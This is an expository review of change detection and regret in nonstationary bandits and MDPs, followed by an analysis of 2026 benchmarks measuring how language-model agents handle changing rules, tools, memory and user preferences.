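| Any pattern with V = 10 | Restarts on the best schedule for that V | V^(1/3)T^(2/3) | 21,500 |
| Any pattern with V = 10 | Learns the window length as it goes | (V + 1)^(1/4)T^(3/4) | 58,000 |
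| Any pattern with V = 10 | Fixes the window without knowing V | (V + 1)T^(2/3) | 110,000 |

These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparison but not for predicting a real agent's losses. They are also for the simplest bandits. For bandits whose rewards depend linearly on many features, Wei and Luo report that several proofs for windows and similar methods contained an error, and that the corrected proofs give only the weaker rate V^(1/4)T^(3/4).

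### Detecting a change point

The classic method for detecting an abrupt change is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. The detector keeps a running score. For each new observation x, it compares how likely x would be after the change with how likely it was before:

new score = max(0, old score + ln[ p_after(x) / p_before(x) ]).

When the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm. Suppose the robot's corridor was open on 90% of trips and might now be open on only 60%. A blocked trip is four times as likely after this change, so it adds ln(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 to the score. An open trip subtracts 0.41. While the rate is still 90%, the score tends to fall by an average of 0.23 a trip. The floor at zero keeps a long run of mostly open trips from building up a negative score that would delay a later alarm. Once the rate is 60%, the score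 rises by an average of 0.31 a trip.

This average climb is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and old distributions, a measure of how easily data can tell them apart. The threshold depends on how many false alarms are acceptable. By chance alone, the score reaches a height h with a probability that shrinks roughly as e^(−h), so the threshold needs to be about the logarithm of the desired time between false alarms. The delay before a true alarm is therefore about

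ln(mean time between false alarms) / KL divergence.

At one false alarm per 10,000 trips, this gives a delay of 9.2/0.31, or about 30 trips. The delay grows with the logarithm of the number of trips per false alarm, so allowing only one per million trips would raise it to only about 44.

A fall from 90% to 85% is much harder to detect. The KL divergence is only 0.012, so the formula gives a delay of about 750 trips. But it is accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. Wald's approximation, a finer calculation, gives about 300 trips for this fall and about 22 for the fall to 60%. The long delay does no harm here, because the corridor is still the better route when it is open 85% of the time.

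The total loss from detecting a change slowly depends on how the loss at each observation grows with the size of the change. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies an agent that tracks an average, such as the demand for rides in one part of a city, and whose loss is the square of its error. A shift of size Δ typically takes a number of observations proportional to 1/Δ² to detect, and adds a loss of Δ² at each one until then. The two effects cancel, so small shifts cause about as much total loss as large ones, and often less because they may end before any agent could detect them. Gafni and colleagues conclude that an agent should not try to catch every change. If the loss is proportional to Δ itself, as in the bandit above, the total before detection is about 1/Δ, so small differences that last a long time cause the most loss. This is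 why the adversary in the lower bound chose differences of 0.0215.

Missing one change can make the next harder to detect. Suppose the corridor is open on 90% of trips for 500 trips, then on 86% for another 500, and the detector misses this fall. If the rate then rises to 88%, it will match the average of the first 1,000 trips, and a detector that uses this average as its reference will miss the rise too. Gafni and colleagues call this "endogenous confounding" because the agent's own failure to discard old data distorts its reference.

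The Anytime Tracking CUSUM algorithm does not need to know the rates before and after a change. It splits the observations since the last restart at every possible point and compares the average before each split with the average after it. If the largest difference, adjusted for the amount of data on each side, passes a slowly rising threshold, the algorithm restarts. Its total squared error provably grows roughly in proportion to the number of stable periods times the logarithm of the length of the run, which nearly matches the paper's lower bound. This result requires no minimum size for the changes and no minimum time between them. But the agent in this problem gets a new observation at every step whatever it does, whereas a bandit sees only the results of the options it chooses.

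### When ordinary behaviour reveals nothing

A robot that never takes the detour has no evidence that the detour has improved. Its data have the same distribution before and after the change, so for CUSUM the KL divergence is zero and the expected detection delay is infinite.

Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, study this problem for machines with hidden faults. A joint that a robot arm's current task hardly uses, or a spare actuator in an industrial system, can weaken without changing the machine's performance or sensor readings until a new task needs that part. Nguyen and Huynh call a change "dormant" when the current policy produces the same distribution of observations with or without it. Passive detection only monitors the data that the policy already produces, so it cannot find a dormant change however long it runs. An agent can find one through active detection,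 which means deliberately doing something that would reveal the fault.

In this method, the agent can make a limited number of test movements, each exercising one part. After each test, it compares the response with predictions for a healthy part and a faulty one, and updates its probabilities for where the fault is. It then chooses the next test by how much it should reduce the expected loss on future tasks, relative to the resources the test uses. The agent uses further tests to estimate how much strength the part has left. It does all this before it knows its next task, and for each possible task it prepares either a corrected policy or a decision to use a safe fallback. The method assumes that at most one part has changed and that the agent can predict how a faulty part would respond, so it is better suited to wear in a known machine than to an unfamiliar kind of change.

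How often should an agent probe? Suppose changes come every D rounds, each probe costs c, and n probes are enough to reveal a change that costs l a round until the agent finds it. If the agent probes in a share p of its rounds, it pays about pcD for probes and loses up to nl/p while it waits for the evidence. The total is smallest when

p = √( nl / (cD) ),

and it is then 2√(nlcD). For the robot, a trip by the detour costs 2 points while the corridor is better, and failing to notice an improved detour costs 1 point a trip. One trial is enough because the detour is always open. If such changes come every 10,000 trips, the robot should try the detour about once in 140 trips, at a total cost of about 280 points. Trying it once in 20 trips would cost about 1,000.

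### Detecting changes without knowing how often they come

The right probing rate depends on D, which is usually unknown to the agent. In 2021, Wei and Luo proposed MASTER, an algorithm that requires no information about the number or size of the changes. It wraps around an ordinary learning algorithm designed for a constant environment.

MASTER runs several copies of the learning algorithm on schedules of different lengths. In a typical version, a block of 1,024 rounds has one copy that covers the whole block, an average of eight copies that each get 16 rounds at random times, and others with lengths in between. When schedules overlap, only the copy with the shortest one acts and learns, and the rest pause. Each new copy starts without data, so it tries options that the longer-running copies have abandoned. This lets short copies find large changes quickly, while longer copies collect enough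 data to find smaller ones.

Each copy also makes an optimistic estimate of the best reward available, and MASTER compares these estimates with the rewards it earns. It restarts everything if a copy finishes with an average reward well above an earlier estimate, because something has probably improved. It also restarts everything if rewards fall further below the estimates than ordinary learning would explain, because something has probably got worse. According to Wei and Luo's theorem, MASTER's regret grows as the smaller of √(LT) and V^(1/3)T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, in bandits and in MDPs with episodes of fixed length. An agent that knows L and V has the same rates.

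The logarithmic factors left out of MASTER's guarantee matter a great deal in practice. Gerogiannis and colleagues (2024) put the constants and logarithms back into its two tests. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the averages that the tests compare can differ by at most 1. But for a run of a million rounds, they calculate thresholds above 15 for the first test and above 5 for the second, even with the most favourable settings, so neither test can detect a change. They prove that both tests can work only if the run lasts at least 1.24 billion rounds. For a bandit with two options and the settings that Wei and Luo propose, the minimum is 143 billion.

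Until then, MASTER restarts more or less at random. Its guaranteed limit on regret is also no use in runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, because it is higher than T, the most that an agent with rewards between 0 and 1 can lose in T steps. At a thousand steps a second, a run of that length would take more than 12,000 years. In Gerogiannis and colleagues' simulations of bandits with abrupt changes, MASTER consistently did worse than methods that restart when a standard change detector raises an alarm.

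The same three researchers later found a more basic problem. MASTER decides at random when to schedule each copy. One step of Wei and Luo's proof considers only the cases in which a certain event occurs, which changes the probabilities of the schedules, but the proof still uses the original ones. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) say they know of no way to repair the error. The regret bound could still be true, but it currently has no valid proof.

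DARLING, their replacement, separates detection from learning. An ordinary learning algorithm runs most of the time, but at regular intervals the agent spends a whole episode choosing actions at random and uses the results only to look for changes. For every combination of state, action and step in the episode, DARLING keeps one record of rewards and further records of which state came next. It applies a change detector to each record. If any detector raises an alarm, DARLING discards all the records and restarts the learning algorithm.

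DARLING can therefore detect a change in dynamics without waiting for rewards to fall, and it can detect when actions that the learned policy never takes have improved. Its regret grows as √(NT), where N is the number of changes and T the number of episodes. The probing calculation above gives the same square root, since D is roughly T/N. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove the first lower bounds for MDPs with abrupt changes, and DARLING matches these bounds up to logarithmic factors when the number of states is finite. In their experiments, it consistently outperformed earlier methods, including on tasks with gradual drift, which the theory doesn't cover.

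The guarantee holds only if changes are far enough apart for the detectors to collect evidence between them, and if random actions have some chance of reaching every state where a change might occur. The number of records also grows quickly with the size of the task. A task with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps needs 800 records of rewards and 8,000 of transitions. When there are too many states to list, DARLING needs a known mathematical structure that links them, and matching the lower bound also requires knowing how easily its probes can reach the relevant parts of that structure. A whole episode of random actions is acceptable in a simulation but could be dangerous on a road or in a hospital.

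### How much computation does one change require?

An agent that knows exactly what has changed still has to work out its new best policy. A single change can alter the best action in almost every state, so updating a stored table of actions can be slow. Papadimitriou and Peng asked whether an agent could avoid this by tracking only the approximate value of the best policy from the starting state.

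They considered a minimal change to the MDP, in which the whole probability of one outcome moves to another for a single action in a single state. Let M be the number of combinations of state, action and step. They proved that, in the worst case, handling each such change takes time nearly proportional to M, almost as much as solving the whole problem again. This holds even if the agent only has to tell whether the best policy is worth at least a quarter of the maximum reward or less than a hundredth of it.

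The proof depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns a problem called k-SAT. The problem is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most k of the variables. Trying every combination of values takes about 2ⁿ steps, and according to SETH, no algorithm does substantially better once k is large.

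Papadimitriou and Peng linked this to MDPs through another problem. Given two lists of n small sets, the task is to decide whether any set in the second list lies entirely inside a set in the first. If SETH is true, this takes close to n² steps, even when we know that either such a set exists or no two sets overlap much. They built an MDP whose states represent the sets in the first list, then changed its transitions to represent each set in the second list in turn. Whenever one of these sets lies inside a set in the first list, the best policy becomes much more valuable. About n changes are enough to solve the problem, so if solving it takes close to n² steps, each change must take about n steps to process on average.

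SETH is now known to be false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published algorithms that solve k-SAT much faster. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2 to a power proportional to n log log n / √(log n), for any fixed k. This power grows more slowly than n, which contradicts SETH. Papadimitriou and Peng proved that fast updates are impossible unless SETH is false, so their result is still correct but no longer rules out fast updates.

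The new algorithms do not show that fast updates are possible either. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) explains that a related conjecture about the Orthogonal Vectors problem is still open. In its basic form, this problem asks whether two lists of n strings of zeros and ones contain a pair, one from each list, with no 1 in the same position. SETH implied that solving it takes time close to n², but the new k-SAT algorithms are not known to lead to a faster method. Asking whether a set A lies inside a set B is the same kind of question, because A lies inside B exactly when it shares nothing with the elements outside B. A version of Papadimitriou and Peng's result for nearly exact values could perhaps rest on this conjecture instead.

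Other replacements are less certain to help. Brunner and colleagues show that many results about problems that take exponential time still hold under an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. But this hypothesis rules out only k-SAT algorithms that are far faster than the ones a quick update method would provide, so the same argument does not prove the result. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) proposes a new hypothesis, about puzzles whose conditions get longer as n grows, under which Orthogonal Vectors would still be hard. Researchers can also try to prove limits without any hypothesis, but the known ones are much weaker. For example, *Amortized Cell-Probe Lower Bounds for Dynamic Boolean Problems* (2026) cites a limit for tracking which points in a changing network are connected, but this minimum time per operation grows only as the logarithm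 of the network's size.

The refutation also weakens one argument for restarting. In 2024, Gerogiannis and colleagues cited Papadimitriou and Peng's result as their reason for concentrating on methods that restart. They reasoned that if updating a solution takes as much computation as finding a new one, an agent loses little by starting again. The statistical argument for restarting, that old evidence misleads the agent after an abrupt change, does not depend on SETH.

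Papadimitriou and Peng's other result concerns an agent that gains a new action while its existing actions keep working as before. The agent can then update its estimate of the best policy's value in time that depends on the number of steps and the accuracy required, not on the number of states.

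## How do language-model agents cope when tools, code and rules change?

Language-model agents rarely have a change detector such as CUSUM, so they must infer changes from the scores, error messages and tool results they read as text. Several benchmarks published in 2026 measure how well they do this. Some have no run in which nothing changes, which makes it hard to separate the harm done by a change from the ordinary difficulty of the task.

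### A hidden rule that changes without notice

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents decisions governed by a hidden rule, then changed the rule without telling them. In one of the 256 test episodes, the agent plans production in a factory. For each work order, it sees eight measurements, such as the hours of labour remaining and whether the assembly line is speeding up or slowing down. It then picks one of four actions, from leaving the schedule alone to moving the order elsewhere. The hidden rule uses only three of these measurements, which it combines into a score between −1 and 1. A higher score favours a stronger action.

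The agent knows that the rule belongs to one of four types, but not which type applies or which measurements count. The rule may add up the three measurements, require all of them to pass a threshold, require at least one to pass, or check them in order of priority.

An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, a previously irrelevant measurement replaces one of the three relevant ones, and the effect of another relevant measurement reverses. In the factory, for example, the best response to an accelerating line is at first a weaker action and later a stronger one. The change alters the best action in half of the later cases. In MDP terms, the reward function changes, because the agent's choices do not affect which cases come next, though Wang and colleagues describe this as a change in environmental dynamics.

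Before each batch, the agent can invent up to 16 test cases and see what all four actions would earn in each. These probes do not count towards its score, and their results stay in its context. After the agent decides the real cases, the software deletes them and the agent's choices, keeping only the points earned. The agent can therefore tell from a run of low scores that something is wrong, but not what it is.

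The main measure, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for nearly correct choices. For each case, let p be the share of the gap between the worst and best action that the agent's choice recovers. Then

calibrated accuracy = (average p − average p of random choices) / (1 − average p of random choices).

Random choices score 0% on average and perfect ones 100%. In one factory case, the four actions were worth 0.14, 0.50, −0.31 and −0.33 points. Leaving the schedule alone, worth 0.14, recovers 57% of the gap between the worst and best actions. A random choice recovers 40% on average, so leaving the schedule alone earns some credit.

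Wang and colleagues ran the test in the standard setting described so far and in three variants that each change one thing. In one variant the rule never changes, in another the decided cases stay in the agent's context, and in the third the agent has to probe before every batch.

| Model | Standard | Rule never changes | Past cases kept | Forced to probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3% | not run | not run | not run |
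| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9% | 67.6% | 70.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7% | 50.6% | 33.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1% | 41.1% | 51.5% | 32.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 20.6% | 22.8% | 36.5% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3% | 12.4% | 28.2% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 8.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |

Wang and colleagues report that removing the change added 6.2 points on average and keeping past cases added 9.4. These averages exclude Qwen3.5-9B. Across all seven models that ran in every setting, the average gains were 5.3 and 10.3 points.

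The models also varied widely around the averages. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 14.7 points when the rule stayed the same, and outscored GPT-6 Sol in that condition. It can learn a hidden rule well, so the rule change explains much of why it scored low on the standard test. The two weakest models gained less than a point because they had hardly learned the original rule, so changing it made little difference.

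### Noticing a change, gathering evidence and using it

Six of the eight models did clearly better than chance before the change. They dropped by an average of 26.9 points in the first batch after it, then partly recovered. In the last two batches, each of the six was still between 6.9 and 19.2 points below its own earlier level.

Statistical noise cannot explain the slow recovery. The delivery robot needed about 30 trips to detect that its corridor was blocked more often because single trips vary by chance, but in AdaExploreBench the same case always earns the same points under the same rule. If an agent repeats an old probe, a single different result is enough to show that the rule has changed. One probe might miss the change, since some cases earn the same points under both rules, but the agent can repeat up to 16 before each batch. Few models repeated many. After the change, GPT-6 Luna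 repeated an average of 0.7 old probes per episode and Gemma 4 12B only 0.1, while GPT-6 Sol repeated 7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 10.

The researchers also had each agent report which measurements mattered, and in which direction, just before the change and again at the end of the episode. The two reports were identical in 36% of episodes overall, 66% for GPT-6 Luna and 12% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Within a single model, agents tended to report the change more accurately in episodes where they repeated more probes. Rechecking may help agents notice changes, but agents that already suspect a change may also recheck more.

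When the agents had to probe before every batch, the seven models' average number of distinct probes rose from 43 to 63 per episode, but their accuracy did not improve, and GPT-6 Sol lost 7.9 points. Six of the seven did better when their past cases stayed in context, and four of these gained more than 15 points. Wang and colleagues infer that the models can learn from good evidence but choose uninformative probes, though they did not measure probe quality directly.

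Deleting past cases also makes the standard setting harder than many real deployments, where an agent can usually reread its recent decisions. But old cases can mislead an agent, and Qwen3.8-27B lost 3.9 points when it kept them. It made less than half as many probes as before and almost never repeated one, so it may have kept relying on cases decided under the old rule.

An agent can run informative probes and still draw the wrong conclusion. In the factory episode, GPT-6 Sol ran two probes after the change that differed only in whether the line was slowing down or speeding up. When the line was speeding up, reordering the work earned less and overtime earned more, so acceleration now called for a stronger action. The agent identified the newly relevant measurement but did not revise its view of the direction. For a work order on a rapidly slowing line, it chose the strongest action, which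 turned out to be the worst, and it still reported the old direction at the end of the episode.

Across all models, the agents' reports captured 33.5% of the replaced measurements but only 10.8% of the reversed directions. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts a reversal only if the agent had the direction right both before and after the reversal. Even so, the agents seem better at adding a new factor than at reversing a belief about an old one.

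GPT-6 Sol scored only 0.6 points higher when the rule never changed, which is hard to explain. Wang and colleagues attribute the small gain to the model already being near its ceiling. But in the standard setting, it too lost accuracy after the rule changed and did not fully recover, so it should have scored noticeably higher without the change. It may have explored less when nothing went wrong, since it made only 57 distinct probes without the change, compared with 99 in the standard setting.

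The benchmark covers one kind of moderate-sized change. The eight models it tests include neither OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nor any model from Anthropic.

### Tasks that come in successive versions

An agent often doesn't need to detect a change, because the new version of a task comes with new instructions. In *EvoArena*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this situation by turning existing benchmarks into chains of related tasks. They took 89 jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal and wrote three or four later versions of each. In one chain, the goal is always to publish a web page on port 8080 of a server. Successive versions change how the agent must deploy the page, which folder it belongs in, who has permission to edit it and which branch of the code the agent may use. Each version keeps the earlier changes unless it explicitly revises them. About half the updates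 change the location or format of a task's inputs and outputs.

For software, the researchers built 50 chains of 5 to 15 steps from the real histories of open-source projects. At each step, the agent has to write a change that the project's developers once made, without breaking existing features. Before the next step, the researchers install the developers' own solution so that the agent's mistakes don't carry over into later steps. The remaining chains are multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences shift over a long conversation history.

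Step accuracy is the share of individual tasks or questions that the agent gets right. Chain accuracy is stricter, counting a terminal or preference chain only if the agent gets every item in it right. For a software chain, the agent gets credit for the share of steps it completes before its first failure.

| Domain | Size | Average step accuracy | Average chain accuracy | Best step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
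| Terminal | 441 tasks in 89 chains | 43.6% | 21.5% | 62.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| Software | 493 steps in 50 chains | 27.9% | 10.0% | 49.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Preferences | 505 questions in 313 chains | 47.3% | 40.0% | 51.5% (Kimi K2.6) |

The average step accuracy over the three domains was 39.6%. The eight models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1, MiniMax M2.7, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 31B. Xu and colleagues' memory method, EvoMem, raised the average by 1.5 points.

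Chain accuracy is lower than step accuracy mostly because an agent must solve every step to complete a chain. GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the terminal tasks. If its successes had been spread at random, it would have completed about 10% of five-task chains (0.628⁵). It completed 31.8%, so its successes were concentrated in certain chains, as one would expect if some jobs are easy in every version and others are hard in every version. The preference chains average only 1.6 questions, which leaves little room for a gap. Chain accuracy is still useful to an operator who needs an agent to handle every release of a workflow, but a low figure does not show that the agent got worse as changes accumulated.

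The 39.6% average has the same limitation. Xu and colleagues write that strong agents "degrade substantially in evolving environments", but their terminal average pools the 89 original tasks with the 352 later versions. An agent that scored 43.6% on both groups would not have degraded. The terminal agent in the main test also has no memory of earlier versions, so each version is a new task to it, and an outdated memory of a folder or command cannot cause it to fail. Comparing the same agent on original and later versions, with and without a record of the earlier ones, would measure the harm from change much better.

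The software chains offer a more direct check, because existing features have their own tests. In an analysis of three models, about 9% of the agents' changes broke a feature that should have kept working. The same models completed only 12% to 30% of all steps, so the agents probably failed to deliver a new feature much more often than they broke an old one.

### When tools appear and disappear

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares agents before and after their tools change. Its system, ProEvolve, represents an online shop as a graph. Each node is a piece of information, such as a customer's identity or an order number, and each link is a relation or a tool that leads from one piece to another. A program edits this graph and rewrites the shop's software to match, so a new feature comes with the data and tools it needs.

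The shop starts with 51 tools and goes through three changes in a row. First it gains a new capability, such as paying in instalments. Then it gains shortcuts, such as a single tool that returns a customer's purchase history, which used to take several calls. Finally it loses some tools or information. Li and colleagues generated 50 such sequences. In each version, a simulated customer makes requests in stages and moves to the next stage only when the agent has found the necessary facts. The success rate is the share of stages the agent completes.

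| Model | Original shop | New capability | Shortcuts added | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Additions did little harm and often helped. Removals lowered every model's score by 0.03 to 0.32 compared with the version just before. GPT-5 averaged 20.6 tool calls per task after the removals, up from 8.1 in the original shop, though its conversations were hardly longer. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to repeated calls to tools that no longer worked. In every version of the shop, the most common error was using a wrong or outdated tool.

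Every version has its own tasks, drawn from the tools available in it, so some of the drop after the removals could come from harder tasks. The comparisons therefore don't isolate the effect of each change, even though Li and colleagues describe them as counterfactual. All five models date from 2025, so the size of the drop may differ for newer ones.

The researchers also gave the agents a record of their work in an earlier version of the shop, either as a full transcript or as a summary. Most models then made fewer tool calls, but their success rate stayed the same or fell, probably because they relied on the record instead of exploring and some of it was out of date. DeepSeek V3.2 benefited from both kinds of record. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with the transcript and worse with the summary, possibly because a summary keeps the claim that a tool works but drops the details of when it worked.

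### How an agent ages while its weights stay the same

An agent's reliability can decline even if its surroundings stay the same, because its memory keeps growing. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a benchmark called AgingBench, which simulates an assistant talking to one user over 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The user mentions a set of facts in the first eight sessions, and the researchers ask the same questions about them at ten points between session 8 and session 50. Because the questions and their answers stay the same, a falling score means the agent has become less reliable, a decline that EvoArena's averages cannot show.

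Much of the later conversation contains similar information. In one history, the user gives a library membership number in an early session and later mentions an uncle's number and a cousin's. The user's own number never changes, but each added number gives the agent another chance to confuse them. The answers remain recoverable, since GPT-6 Sol answered 99% of the benchmark's questions correctly when it read the complete history.

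The results depend on both the model and how it stores its history. Each cell in this table gives accuracy on the early facts at session 8 and then session 50.

| Model | Reads the full history | Searches the raw record | Writes and edits its own notes | Repeatedly condenses its memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93% → 8% | 95% → 58% | 48% → 19% | 52% → 7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 97% → 32% | 96% → 44% | 45% → 18% | 39% → 4% |
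| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99% → 79% | 98% → 62% | 93% → 88% | 78% → 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% → 94% | 99% → 62% | 90% → 87% | 49% → 2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% → 97% | 98% → 69% | 97% → 92% | 91% → 8% |

Newer models have nearly eliminated the decline for agents that read everything or keep their own notes, but have barely reduced it for agents that search a raw record. Although the right entry is still in the record, similar entries crowd it out of the search results, so the model never receives it. When given the relevant entries directly, GPT-6 Luna almost never answered wrongly.

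Agents can also give outdated answers about facts that change. In one history, for example, the user changes coworking spaces several times. At session 50, GPT-6 Luna gave outdated answers to 54% of questions about such facts when it searched a raw record, 85% when it used MemoryOS, a system that stores memories in layers, and 6% when it used its own notes. With the memory that repeatedly condensed itself, only 4% of its answers were outdated, but by then that memory had lost 97% of the facts that never changed. A designer who chooses a memory system only for how well it tracks updates could therefore end up with one that loses most other facts.

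Some questions, such as how many coworking spaces the user has had, depend on the whole sequence of changes. As the number of changes grew, the agent's accuracy on these counts fell almost to zero, even when it could see the full history. It could still name the current space.

Routine upgrades can also damage an agent's memory. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintains the memory, leaving the stored contents and the model that answers questions unchanged. When the much older GPT-4o mini took over notes kept by GPT-6 Luna, the agent lost 18% of the stored facts by session 50, beyond what it would have lost anyway. Switching to a newer model can also cause losses. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a memory that Haiku 4.5 had been condensing, the extra loss was 64%, because the newer model condensed more aggressively. Agents that store raw records or separate extracted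 items lost almost nothing in these swaps. Operators whose model is about to be retired would therefore benefit from keeping the raw record as well as the notes.

These failures are hard to spot from an agent's replies. As its searches got worse, GPT-4o mini rarely answered that it did not know and increasingly gave somebody else's details. The instructions asked for only a name or number, which made it less likely to express doubt. But Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem when they turned the questions into tasks, such as writing an email to "my current nutritionist" without being given the name. Accuracy was lower than with direct questions. Most of the failed replies looked like finished drafts but contained a blank or the wrong name, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

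### Evidence from real use

AgingBench's sessions, AdaExploreBench's decisions and ProEvolve's shop are all simulated. EvoArena's software chains come from real projects, but the agents worked on them in a test environment. None of the four tracks a deployed agent through months of work, and Zhu and colleagues say a comparison with records from live systems still needs to be done.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, come closer to real use by using prompts that people sent to deployed models. They study how performance depends on the gap between a model's training prompts and those it receives later. To control this gap, they trained 81 models themselves, on 4.68 million prompts in total, and tested them on 57,600 others. Their 192 comparisons cover prompts from later periods, different groups of users and different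 regions.

Seegmiller and Preum report that even moderate shifts came with large drops in performance, averaging 73%. The abstract does not specify what the 73% is a percentage of, so it cannot be compared with the percentage-point drops in the other studies or read as the share of answers that became wrong. The figure also averages over three kinds of shift, so it does not estimate how much a model declines as it gets older. Losses were especially common between user groups and between regions. For shifts over time, the paper reports a correlation between the size of the shift and the loss.

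A shift in prompts, where users start asking for things that training covered poorly, is closer to novelty than to a change in rules or tools. An agent could face this problem on its first day if its users were unlike those in its training data.

An agent's overall success rate can fall because users bring harder requests, even if the agent itself has not got worse. To check for a real decline, an operator could give the agent the same set of tasks, with known answers, every few weeks. Giving the same test to a fresh copy without the accumulated memory would show whether the memory had caused the decline. User complaints would be a poor substitute for these tests, because the agent may send a finished-looking email with the wrong name in it before anyone notices.

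## Do assistants notice when a user's preferences have changed?

The simulated user in AgingBench tells the assistant about each new coworking space. A change in what the user likes, which for the assistant is a change in the reward function, is harder to spot because someone may start to want shorter answers or gentler advice without saying so.

### How often preferences change

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks. They listed six of their preferences that it might affect and rated each one on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, they reported whether they had done it and rated the same preferences again.

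The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. In 17.5% of these, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. A person with one such event every two weeks would have a shift this large about every 11 weeks.

This figure depends heavily on what counts as a change. At a threshold of two points, 45.7% of events qualify, but at four points only 6.6% do. Ratings also vary between surveys when nothing has happened. The calculation leaves out planned events that fell through, and ratings from around those events would show how much of the change is ordinary variation. The sample is also narrow, since all but one of the participants were under 40 and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. Because the study covers events that people planned, it is a poor guide to the effects of illness or redundancy.

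Any single preference changes less often. In qualifying events, an average of 2.61 of the six ratings changed, or about 8% of all ratings (0.175 × 2.61/6). The true share is somewhat higher, because this excludes events in which only one rating or all six changed. Even so, an assistant that kept its existing view of a particular preference after hearing about an event would usually be right.

### A simulated user with known preferences

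Records of real conversations rarely show when or why a preference changed, so researchers cannot be sure which reply the user would have wanted. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the preferences first and generating the conversations from them.

Their program creates a simulated user with a set of linked preferences that the assistant never sees. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate chosen to fit the human study. When a change occurs, a language model writes the event together with new values for two to five linked preferences, so that the event plausibly explains the changes. The user mentions the event in a short conversation but does not say what they now prefer. Later conversations sometimes reflect the new preferences. After six months, a typical history has about 4,300 turns, or 163,000 tokens.

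One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, she asks for support after a breakup and responds warmly to stories and imagery. That autumn, her restaurant has a fire and she wins a national heritage award, and the program changes her preference to step-by-step plans. In December, the day before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost. The tested model must choose one of five replies, all of which suit the occasion. The correct one gives her three steps for the next day. Another describes her walking to City Hall as if in a film, the kind of reply she would have liked in September.

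Including the old preference among the wrong answers helps separate two kinds of error. A model that has forgotten what the user likes should spread its errors evenly across the four wrong answers, 25% each, while a model that remembers the old preference but has not updated it should choose the old one more often. Many earlier tests could not detect this second error. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, notes that preference benchmarks reward an agent for following a stored preference but not for correctly setting aside one that has lapsed.

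### What 25 models chose

HorizonBench has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, and 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed. Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8%. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. On average, 29.2% of the wrong answers matched the old preference. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower on average for changed preferences than for unchanged ones.

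The below-chance scores result from how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They gave each candidate question to five models without the full history and kept only the 9.4% that all five answered wrongly. The filter is useful because multiple-choice options can give away the answer. In *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), models scored so well on multiple-choice questions about preferences that the researchers suspected they were picking the option that looked different from the rest. But the filter favours questions whose correct answer looks unlikely, so a model that learns nothing from the history will do worse than guessing. When Li and colleagues required only three of the five models to fail, the average score rose from 27.0% on a comparable set to 38.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%.

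Most of the difficulty therefore has little to do with change. The models answered only 27.9% of the questions about unchanged preferences correctly, so their scores would have been low even if no preference had changed. The 2.7-point gap between questions about unchanged and changed preferences is a better measure of the harm done by change. The gap is small, but all 25 models showed it, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 4.2 points. Some of it could still come from other differences between the two groups of questions.

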